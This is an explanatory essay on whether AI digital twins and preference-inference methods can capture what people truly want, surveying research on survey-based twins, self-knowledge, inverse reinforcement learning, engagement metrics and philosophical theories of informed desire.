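On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For each question, *correlation* measures how closely the twins' answers rise and fall with their humans' answers from person to person. It is 1 if they move together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

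| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers score 0.629 on this measure, so an accuracy of 0.748 is only a modest improvement. Scores tend to be high because even a bad guess is seldom at the opposite end of the scale. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, always choosing the midpoint would score 0.75. The twins with full data were only 0.014 more accurate than a model given no information about the person, and the difference between full data and demographics was too small to distinguish from chance. The correlation did improve with more data, but only to 0.197, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

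Correlation can rise sharply while accuracy barely changes. In one study, participants rated how much they felt a lack of control. Twins built from demographics had a correlation of 0.105 with their humans, and twins built from the full data had 0.555. Accuracy was 0.892 for the first set of twins and 0.907 for the second.

Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen using the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, so each is off by one point. Twins built from full data might answer 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but get the order and distance between the two people right.

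Someone who wants to know which of a thousand customers are keenest on a product needs the twins' ratings to correlate with the customers' own, and it doesn't matter if every twin rates the product a point too high. But an assistant acting for Ruth needs to know her own view. If she is mildly against something and her twin is mildly in favour, the assistant will buy it, however accurately the twins rank the customers.

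Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated correlations across questions for each participant, which gives much higher figures than calculating them across participants for each question. Some of that correlation can come from patterns shared by most people, such as calling themselves more agreeable than neurotic. This may be how twins given only demographics reached a correlation of 0.73 on the Big Five in Park's study, even though their average error was no smaller than if everyone had been given the average score.

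Even so, the Columbia results are more discouraging than Park's, and the choice of model explains little of the difference. The main Columbia twins used GPT-4.1, but Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and no set-up raised the average correlation above 0.232. The choice of questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews contain the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions they scored and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins from a large German household survey, tested them on other questions from the same survey, and got a correlation of up to 0.590.

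The Columbia questions were less related to what the model knew about each person. To check how well the data could predict the answers, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical program on other participants' answers to the same question. Even with 650 such answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that 500 answers about personality, reasoning and money contain only a little information about whether someone will share a given article, whatever program is used.

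When a model has little information about someone, it gives the typical answer. The Columbia twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, when they gave several older models a person's social-media posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. The posts did not consistently help, and for people with very high or very low scores the answers often stayed near the middle. Twins are therefore least reliable for unusual people, which an average over everyone hides. In the Columbia data, twins also tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

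### Repeating a person's mistakes

Many of the twins' errors come from too much knowledge. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, about 10% of participants gave the right number, 54, compared with 98.8% of their twins. Asked whether to accept a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing them against a flu with a 10% chance of killing them, about 45% of people refused, compared with 4% of twins.

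A twin can score perfectly only if it repeats its human's mistakes. This does no harm on geography questions, but people also make mistakes about themselves. Suppose Ruth answers fifty yes-or-no questions about her habits and gets five wrong, including the one about cooking from scratch. A twin that matched all fifty answers would score 100% while misdescribing five of her habits, and a program that described all her habits correctly would score 90%. Asking Ruth again two weeks later would not reveal the five mistakes if she repeated them.

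How often people are wrong about themselves depends on what they are asked. The classic evidence of such errors concerns people's reasons for their choices. In what looked like a consumer survey in a shop, Nisbett and Wilson (*Telling More Than We Can Know*, 1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it had played a part, virtually everyone denied it.

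In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon". Later, in a different task, they had to name a detergent. Memorising pairs like this one doubled the share of students who gave the intended answer (here Tide), from 10% to 20% on average. When explaining their answers, students almost never mentioned the pairs, though they could remember them. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

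Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly cause someone to act that way, rather than finding the reasons by introspection. When the real cause is also a plausible one, the report happens to be correct.

If this is right, a twin could reproduce a student's explanation without any special knowledge of that student. A language model has read many plausible explanations, so it can predict that the student will credit Tide's fame. Nisbett and Wilson cite research in which people were less likely to help a stranger in distress when others were present, yet insisted that the others had made no difference. Outsiders who only heard the experiments described made the same mistake. When a twin and its human agree about the human's reasons, they may both be relying on the same common theory, in which case their agreement is no evidence that either knows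 what moved the person.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published a more dramatic test in 2005. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes how participants choose the more attractive of two faces and then explain their choice. On some trials, the experimenter secretly gives them the face they rejected, and they explain why they prefer it. Researchers have since found this effect, called *choice blindness*, in economic, political and moral choices.

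How often people notice the swap depends on the material and on how detection is counted. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that participants detected 34.4% of swaps with neutral faces, which it describes as in line with earlier work, and 17.8% with sad ones. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports a detection rate of 40.5% when experimenters altered people's ratings. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports that people detected 18.9% of swaps immediately and 60.9% by the end of the study, mostly by mentioning them in retrospect.

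The effect of the swap may also last after the person has explained the choice. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that immediately after the swap, people sometimes like the rejected option more. A twin built from such an interview would reproduce a reason for a choice the person never made, and it might score well because the person had come to like that option.

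### How far the doubts reach

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in general. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings experiment tested the wrong thing, because it asked shoppers what caused their decision process, whereas introspection is about the process itself. A shopper might know that she felt each pair in turn and chose the last, but not know that its position had influenced her.

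Choice blindness, the failure to notice that a chosen option has been swapped for another, may be less common than it appears. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence, including pupil measurements, that many participants notice the swap but don't mention it. It suggests that people who do accept the wrong option may have had only a weak or blurred impression of their choice. Someone who only faintly prefers one stranger's face to another has little preference to know, and failing to defend it is weak evidence of how well they know their views on religion or work.

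The best recent evidence for self-knowledge comes from ordinary choices among options with several features, such as homes to rent. In five studies, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make such choices and then describe how they had made them. The researchers used a computational model to infer each person's method from the choices, then compared it with the description. Accuracy varied a good deal between participants but was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

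These findings conflict less than they seem to. The features of a rental home are easy to see, and everyone knows that rent matters. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected people to report an influence correctly when it is noticeable and plausible. People's reports go wrong when the influence is something nobody would think to mention, like an item's position on a table. They can also go wrong when two plausible reasons compete, as when participants in the email-drafting study ranked urgency above effort but chose mainly by effort.

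A twin's high score therefore means more for some questions than for others. Ruth's sincere answer about whether she approves of the death penalty is about the best evidence there is of her view, so a twin that reproduces it has got something right about her. If she says how many evenings a week she cooks, her shopping records could show that she is wrong. If she says why she chose something, both her explanation and her twin's may be plausible guesses.

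### What people can say that their behaviour can't show

Self-reports contain information that behaviour does not, so the twins' weakness with the economic games is not a good reason to replace them with more behavioural data. Frankfurt's three addicts all take the drug, and the quickest way to learn which of them hates the habit is to ask. Park and colleagues value interviews partly because people can bring up what they think matters most, including things no researcher would have put on a questionnaire.

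People can also describe ideals they have never acted on. The survey by Toubia and colleagues includes the Selves questionnaire, devised by the psychologist Tory Higgins and colleagues, in which people describe in their own words who they are, who they would ideally be and who they feel they ought to be. These descriptions come closer than almost anything else in the data to what a person would stand by. They were included in the twins' prompts but not used to score the twins. The 88 questions held back for testing were psychological experiments and decisions about whether to buy things at various prices, so the twins' accuracy doesn't measure how well they captured people's ideals.

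Researchers could test this by withholding people's descriptions of themselves, having each twin write its own description of the person, and asking the person which parts they accept. But people like to appear in a good light, so a model that attributed admirable ideals to everybody would please most of them without capturing anything specific to each person. Twins may lean this way already. In the Columbia studies, correlations were lower on questions where one answer was clearly more respectable, apparently because the twins tended to give that answer.

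Pew Research Center, the American polling organisation, accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more closely, but holds that the point of polling is to ask real people for their views. Someone answering a question can reject its wording or say they have changed their mind since last year, whereas a digital twin can only extrapolate from what is already on record. This limitation is minor when the person is available to correct the twin, but serious when the twin represents a patient who can no longer speak.

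Even a perfect twin would not separate a person's self-reports from the wishes she endorses. It would repeat Ruth's answers about the crisps and the dinners exactly as she gave them, without showing which one she would take back.

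## Why perfect prediction of choices leaves wants undetermined

Suppose a forecaster could predict without error what a person would choose in every situation, including situations that have never come up. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that these predictions would not rule out any account of what the person wants, unless combined with assumptions that no observation could supply.

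Their paper is about *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program watches someone act and looks for a *reward*, a score for each possible action, that would explain what the person did. Engineers usually have the program assume that people choose the action with the highest reward, apart from random slips. But many human mistakes aren't random. If Ruth finishes the open bag of crisps every evening, a program that allows only for random slips will infer that she wants to, even if she doesn't.

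### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore model a person as a reward and a planner. The reward R represents what the person wants, and gives a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. The *planner* p is a rule that takes a reward and returns a *policy*, a complete list of what the person does in each situation. The planner captures everything about how the person turns goals into actions, including skill, haste and bias. If π is the person's actual policy, then p(R) = π.

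The observer knows π exactly, so watching further would add no information. It must infer p and R from π. The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives.

Nobody thinks a real person works like that, and Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. The important question is how much an observer must assume to rule out such planners. For example, Ruth can finish the bag or leave it each evening, and she always finishes it. The paper constructs accounts like the first three in the table for any policy. The last is the account most people would give, with invented numbers.

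| Account of Ruth | Reward for finishing | Reward for leaving | Planner | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Let her finish |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Take the bag away |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Finishes the bag whatever the rewards | Anything, since she wants nothing |
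| Familiar | −0.5 | 0.5 | Chooses well in the shop, gives in to an open bag | Keep large bags out of the house |

All four accounts fit every evening so far and every evening to come. A helper also has no course of action that is safe whatever the person wants. Drawing on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann measure a helper's *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best possible result by the person's true reward. Whatever the helper does, its regret under some reward would be at least half of the greatest possible.

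Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't fully determine rewards. Doubling every reward, for instance, changes neither what a person does nor what they prefer. Other ambiguities disappear when the observer sees the person in more situations, provided the person always acts optimally. If the person may have biases, more situations don't help, because the observer can assume any reward and attribute whatever the person does to the planner, the process that turns rewards into choices.

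### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the facts equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, Occam's razor favours the strange accounts of Ruth over the familiar one.

Applying the planner to the reward must produce her whole policy, so no account that fits can be much shorter than a description of that policy. The greedy account is only slightly longer. It adds a line that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and a line that makes the planner pick the highest score. The anti-greedy account adds two minus signs to the greedy one. The indifferent account needs only the policy and a reward of zero. All three are therefore about as short as an account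 can be.

The familiar account is probably longer, because it contains information that the policy lacks, such as how much Ruth likes crisps and how much harder they are to resist once the bag is open. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. A full account of a shopper would have to specify how strongly anchoring affects that shopper and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

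They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in the familiar account produces another account that fits Ruth's behaviour just as well, is only a few characters longer, and gives her exactly the opposite wishes. So even if the familiar account were the shortest of all, its opposite would be almost as short.

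None of the ways around the argument seems useful. A program's length depends on the programming language, so one could design a language in which the right account is a single character, but only by already knowing the right account. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the indifferent account runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three simple accounts, but it would allow mixtures, such as one in which Ruth is greedy in half of all situations and indifferent in the rest.

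### What people add

People nevertheless judge each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn by watching behaviour. These *normative assumptions* are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as acting more or less rationally. The paper compares the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

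A normative assumption can be uncontroversial. Assuming only that people tend to do what serves their wants rules out the anti-greedy and indifferent accounts of Ruth, so her choices are again evidence of what she wants. Choosing between the greedy account and the familiar one requires a more debatable assumption, such as that her decisions in the shop count for more than what she does once the bag is open.

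People disagree about assumptions of this second kind. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A company that builds one such assumption into a product takes a side in this disagreement, even if its engineers don't notice.

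To test whether looking inside a person's head would avoid the problem, the paper describes an invented poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and has to call or fold. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but her opponent Bob has been playing as if he had it. She calls. She may want money, and call because the odds make her expect to win. Or she may want Bob, and call because his confidence makes her expect to lose, which she hopes will flatter him. In this hand the two wants are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

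If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could settle the matter, because one version would estimate her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. But the reader would have to be sure that the variable named after the cards really stood for the cards, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. Watching how Alice plays when she knows Bob's hand would also help, though drawing a conclusion from that would again mean assuming that she acts to get what she wants.

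### Two users with the same session length

The problem the theorem identifies also arises when both competing explanations are ordinary, unlike the strange accounts of Ruth, which nobody believes. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only how long they stay.

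They treat a user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one considered, and take the considered one's preferences to be the user's real ones, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The user sees a stream of posts or videos, and four quantities determine how a session goes:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could have done instead in the time that one item takes.
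- q is the probability, after each item, that the considered self is still interested in more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, so that the user goes straight on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call it "moreishness". It is a probability and has nothing to do with Armstrong and Mindermann's planner, which happens to have the same letter.

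A session has two stretches. While the considered self is interested, each item brings v − W on average, and this stretch lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. When interest runs out the user would like to leave, but stays for as long as each item appeals to the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, which bring nothing and cost W each. So

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

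If the expected utility is negative, the considered self keeps the user off the platform. For example, two users could both have W = 1 and v = 1.5.

| | q | p | Items the user wanted | Further items | Expected length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented user | 13/14 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Hooked user | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |

The best forecast of the average session is 14 items for both users. This is exactly right, but it does not show that one user gets seven times as much out of the platform as the other.

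An analyst who had the length of every session, not just the average, could notice that the contented user's sessions vary more. But some pairs of users can't be told apart even this way. Suppose v = 3. A user with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 has an expected utility of 16, and a user with q = 0.8 and p = 0.9 has an expected utility of 1. Their session lengths have exactly the same distribution, because a long wanted stretch followed by a short unwanted one gives the same total as a short wanted stretch followed by a long unwanted one.

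The platform does harm when it acts on such forecasts. Suppose it starts with q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and p = 0, which gives sessions of 10 items and a utility of 5. It tries slightly more moreish content, sees sessions lengthen, and continues in that direction. At p = 0.8, sessions have reached 14 items and utility has fallen to 1. At p = 5/6, they reach 15 items and utility is zero. If the platform goes any further, the user quits, and the platform will have recorded steadily rising engagement until then. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this setting the content with the longest sessions always gives the user zero utility.

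Longer sessions can mean less value even when impulse plays no part. Suppose a user watches instructional videos and p = 0. Ten videos worth 1.5 each give a utility of 5, and twenty videos worth 1.2 each give 4. With the second set, the user stays twice as long because it takes longer to learn the same thing.

But engagement is often a good guide to what users want. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if no content is very moreish and all of it is roughly equally valuable, a platform that maximises session length will do nearly as well for its users as one that could see their utility. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, and moreish content to crisps. This fits the audits of social media feeds, where engagement was a poor guide mainly for certain kinds of post.

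### What it costs to find out

A platform could tell the hooked user from the contented user with more than one kind of evidence. This problem is milder than Armstrong and Mindermann's because Kleinberg and colleagues have already assumed whose preferences count.

One remedy is to use several measures of behaviour. In the model, the considered self decides whether to visit, so the number of visits provides information that their length does not. If a change makes sessions longer but fewer people come, the content has probably become harder to stop watching. Visits are easy to count, but the count reveals harm only after people have begun to stay away. It also misleads when people arrive through a video a friend shared elsewhere, because they never decided to visit.

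A platform can also suggest breaks, which give the considered self a chance to leave and make almost no difference to the contented user. If breaks lowered the hooked user's p from 0.8 to 0.5, sessions would shorten from 14 items to 11 and utility would rise from 1 to 4, ignoring the small nuisance of the break. If many users leave straight after a break, the platform learns something about its content, but only by assuming that breaks work as the model describes. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that data alone cannot establish that assumption.

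The proposal to compare quick actions with slower ones has a further difficulty, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe in the essay about the smart pantry. Even the slowest action in the data may be somewhat hasty, so someone has to extend the trend beyond the data to an unhurried choice, which requires a mathematical model of haste. Psychologists have shown that haste makes people rely more on stereotypes, but they have mostly not worked out formulas for how much.

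Partial corrections can still be useful. Researchers tracked users' eyes to measure how much a search result gains from its place on the page, and search engines improved their rankings by correcting for that advantage, without needing a complete theory of what searchers want.

A second remedy is to ask a small sample of people for considered answers. If the hooked user says that they wanted about 10 items and the log shows 14, the difference of 4 equals p/(1 − p), so p is 0.8. Satisfaction surveys can also tell apart the two users whose session lengths follow the same distribution. Satisfaction rises with session length for the user with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, but falls past a certain length for the user with p = 0.9 and q = 0.8.

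Surveys cost far more than logs, so a platform has to apply a few people's answers to many others. Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a pantry company learning that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mind much less. The company could then stock each pantry according to its owner's age and habits. This works on average but fails for a 50-year-old who has thought about it and is happy eating the Doritos. Surveys also depend on people knowing how much they wanted, which is more likely for the length of a session than for the reasons behind a choice. Minimizing regret is also a poor goal by itself, because a user who never visits has nothing to regret.

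### Writing the bias into the model

A third remedy is to model people's biases and infer their wants and biases together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and temptation. Its account of temptation uses a common model from psychology, which multiplies the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd). If k = 1, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 today, while $100 in 30 days is worth about $3.23. Someone with these preferences will plan to wait for the $110, then take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

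Evans and colleagues invented a diner who walks through a small grid of streets to find a meal. On three trips, the diner eats twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café, taking a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. A program that counts choices infers that the diner prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as a random error. The new program gave a 59% probability that the diner prefers the café, because people seldom take a detour to avoid something unless it tempts them. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the diner preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is close to an even split, so the experiment shows that people's judgments are as uncertain as the program's estimate, but not that either is right.

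The program considers only the biases that its designers wrote into it. Evans and colleagues also had no correct answers to check it against, so they used human judges, and they call finding a better standard a priority. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a wrong model of people's wants can lead a machine to make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, applied the same remedy where they could partly check the result. They told language models to care to different degrees about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, in 24 combinations, and had them play three games in which these aims conflicted. They then used the models' moves to estimate both what each model valued and how well it pursued it, allowing for short-sighted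 planning, a tendency to repeat earlier moves and random lapses.

Allowing for these failings predicted new moves better than assuming perfect play, and estimates from one game helped to predict moves in another. The estimated preferences broadly matched the instructions, with some divergences. That match is stronger evidence about preferences than the good predictions are, because the theorem guarantees that accounts with quite different preferences would predict equally well. With human subjects, researchers have no list of instructions to compare the estimates with.

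Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the whole approach of treating each departure from textbook rationality as a mistake and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without it. This approach presupposes that each person contains a rational agent with settled preferences, and that psychology merely gets in its way. If they are right, there may be no fact about which of the two eating places the diner prefers, only about what the diner does when the doughnuts are near and when they are far off. The objection also applies to Kleinberg and colleagues' considered self. It is weaker where the person holds the view that the model attributes to them, as Ruth does when she buys small bags because she knows what she will do with a large one.

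### Do language models fill the gap for themselves?

Writing down every bias by hand would take a long time. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may have picked up people's shared assumptions and may interpret choices as a person would. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with choices that two explanations fit equally well. In one example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of them happen to be in family medicine. An assistant could learn that the patient wants a say in their treatment, or that the patient wants family doctors.

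In the test, a model read 5, 20 or 40 examples in which a user chose between two AI tools. The user always chose the same combination, for instance a tool that put avoiding harm first and spoke formally over a tool that put justice first and spoke informally. The model then had to predict the user's choice when the styles were swapped, so that the harm-avoiding tool spoke informally and the tool that put justice first spoke formally. If it picked the harm-avoiding tool, it had generalised the value, and if it picked the formal one, it had generalised the surface feature.

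Across nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, predictions followed the underlying value 30% of the time. Every model was below 50%, so they were leaning towards the surface feature rather than guessing. More examples made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the rate to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The rate also varied by value, with predictions following tradition 51% of the time and universalism 42%.

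The finding is clear for these models, which date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind today's. It is less clear that the models made an error, because the examples fit both explanations perfectly and nothing in the user's record makes the surface feature the wrong answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues count the value as the right answer because they take values to be what people want to want, in Frankfurt's sense, which is another normative assumption. They acknowledge that values do not always guide choices and that it is not always reasonable to expect a model to predict the choice that fits the value.

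The study also does not show how well people would infer a value from choices alone, the step where the models failed, because people were not tested on it. People who were told which value a user held expected the user to choose accordingly in 91% of cases, but models also did well when they were told the value. Someone who had seen a user pick the formal tool forty times might well bet on formality too.

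The pattern is still a reason for caution in an assistant that acts on someone's behalf. An assistant that has learned a preference for family medicine will be no use if the patient needs a heart specialist. Asking the patient one question would have corrected the mistake, but observing forty more visits to the same kind of doctor would not.

### Taking choice as the standard

All of these remedies involve looking for something behind a person's choices. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argue that economists don't need to do this. If a theory about the mind predicts new choices, economists can test it by looking at choices, and otherwise it adds nothing to economics. The four accounts of Ruth make the same predictions about everything she will ever do, so on this view an economist has no reason to decide between them. The view also implies that saying a policy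 makes her better off means only that she would choose it.

This position is appealing on moral as well as scientific grounds. A company or government that claims to know what people really want, as opposed to what they choose, can use that claim to overrule them, and a rule based only on choices removes this excuse.

But anyone who stocks Ruth's kitchen has to do something, and the accounts recommend different things. "What she would choose" has two answers, because she buys small bags when she is in the shop but makes the opposite choice with a large bag open in front of her. A defender of choice can reasonably reply that her purchases already contain the answer, and they are a better guide than the evenings alone, but the two choices still conflict.

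Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, worked out what an economist can still say in such cases. They describe a choice situation as a set of options X together with an *ancillary condition* d, a feature that may affect the choice but should not affect anyone's evaluation of the options. Examples are the order of a list, the default setting and the time of the decision. In their terms, a person *unambiguously chooses* x over y, written x P\* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition.

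Ruth always buys milk when she can, so milk ranks above going without. She sometimes chooses the small bag over the large one and sometimes the large over the small, so the rule ranks neither above the other. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the ranking never forms a cycle, and that no other rule can rank more options without overruling at least one choice. They advise economists to follow choices when the choices are clear and "to live with whatever ambiguity remains". If people's behaviour is mostly consistent, little ambiguity will remain.

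*Behavioral Welfare Economics* says the advantage of this approach is that it needs no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. The approach does, however, require a judgment about which features of a situation are ancillary rather than part of the option. If every circumstance counted as part of the option, crisps at ten at night and crisps in the shop would be different goods, no option would ever appear in two situations, and past choices would give no guidance. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option, while the moment at which a person decides is part of the deciding and therefore ancillary.

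Their rule does not rank the large and small bags, which is where Ruth needs help. To get an answer, an economist has to discard some of Ruth's choices. Some would discard the evening choice, because temptation distorts it. Others would discard the choice in the shop, because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". They allow economists to discard a choice for a good reason, for instance because somebody confused or manipulated the chooser, but the reason has to come from outside the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same gap, which Bernheim and Rangel can leave open but a machine that must act cannot.

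Even a perfectly consistent record of choices can mislead about what a person wants. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin imagine a woman who must divide a sum of money between herself and a friend. She always divides it equally because she hates to be responsible for leaving a friend with nothing, but she would secretly be delighted if somebody else decided to give her everything. Letting her hand the decision to that person would not reveal this, because handing it over would make her responsible again, so she would still divide the money herself. Her choices all suggest that she wants equal shares, and a forecaster who predicted them would be right every time. The only way to learn what she hopes for is to ask her, and she may not want to say.

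## What it takes to be right about an endorsed wish

The woman who always divides the money equally has a wish that her choices don't reveal and that she may never admit to. To judge whether a predictor has identified such a wish correctly, we need to know what would make it correct. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, usually while trying to define what is good for a person. Anyone testing a predictor of endorsed wishes would have to take sides in several of their disputes.

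### Wanting with the facts in view

People often want things only because they are mistaken about them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and would have an unhappy marriage. People also fail to want things they would enjoy, like someone who has never tasted pineapple and would love it. Philosophers who think that a person's good depends on their desires have therefore mostly focused on the desires the person would have if they knew more.

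Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, which for him mainly meant imagining the thing as fully as possible. People already do something like this when they are unsure about a job offer, try to picture an ordinary week in the job, and trust the desire they have afterwards more than the one they had before.

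Information can also remove a good desire. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and so has reason to look up the times. A fully informed version of that person already knows the times and has no wish to look them up. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this problem by treating the better-informed self as an adviser. The adviser, A+, is the actual person, A, as they would be with complete and vivid knowledge of their own body, mind and circumstances, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to take A's place.

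Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell, and milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus, the better-informed Lonnie, knows this, and also knows that Lonnie would feel much better after drinking clear fluids, though he wouldn't enjoy them much. So Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the clear fluids. Railton adds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and tastes, not because of Lonnie-Plus's opinion. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them.

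The same method works for Ruth's pantry. Ruth-Plus knows how much sugar is in the cereal and would want Ruth to want another brand. Ruth-Plus also knows how tired Ruth is on weekday evenings, and so would not want her to change the soup.

An endorsed wish requires only adequate information, which is less than the full information Railton's theory requires. Much of the trouble with his theory comes from that requirement.

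### Whether one adviser could compare every life

Sobel defends consulting better-informed desires, but in an earlier paper, from 1994, he set out some of the best-known objections to consulting fully informed ones. These objections start from the claims that some lives can be judged only by living them and that living one life can leave a person unable to judge another without bias. Someone who has spent forty years in a monastery, for example, is not well placed to find out what a lifetime of parties is like.

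In the best arrangement Sobel can think of, an adviser lives each possible life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. He argues that even this would fail. Suddenly remembering a monk's life alongside a lifetime of parties is not at all like having been a monk. The process might also drive the adviser mad, or leave them so used to a perfect existence that ordinary life looked worse than death, much as people might despair of their own lives after a severe brain injury.

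In a review, Norlin (1995) summarises a related argument that Connie Rosati made the same year. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would need to be so changeable that they had no settled personality from which to prefer either one.

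Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument and the responses to it, includes other replies. Stephen Campbell argues that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, and that people accept this when they compare flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa denies that an adviser has to take up the standpoint of a life to assess it, since knowing the facts about that life may be enough.

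Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, goes further in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He doubts that having lived a life always makes someone a better judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a very good idea, and he does not want that opinion to count as a reason to supply it. This is a good reply to the demand that the adviser live every life from the inside, but someone then has to decide which of the adviser's experiences improve judgment and which corrupt it.

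These objections are strongest against a theory that has to rank every pair of lives anyone might lead. They hardly affect the advice about Lonnie's milk or Ruth's cereal, because that advice doesn't require anyone to become a different person.

### Why the verdict should matter to the person

Rosati's other objection applies to small decisions too. She holds that what is good for people has to connect with what they care about, and the adviser may care about different things. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this makes the friends feel. But if the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wishes. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them is obsessed with it.

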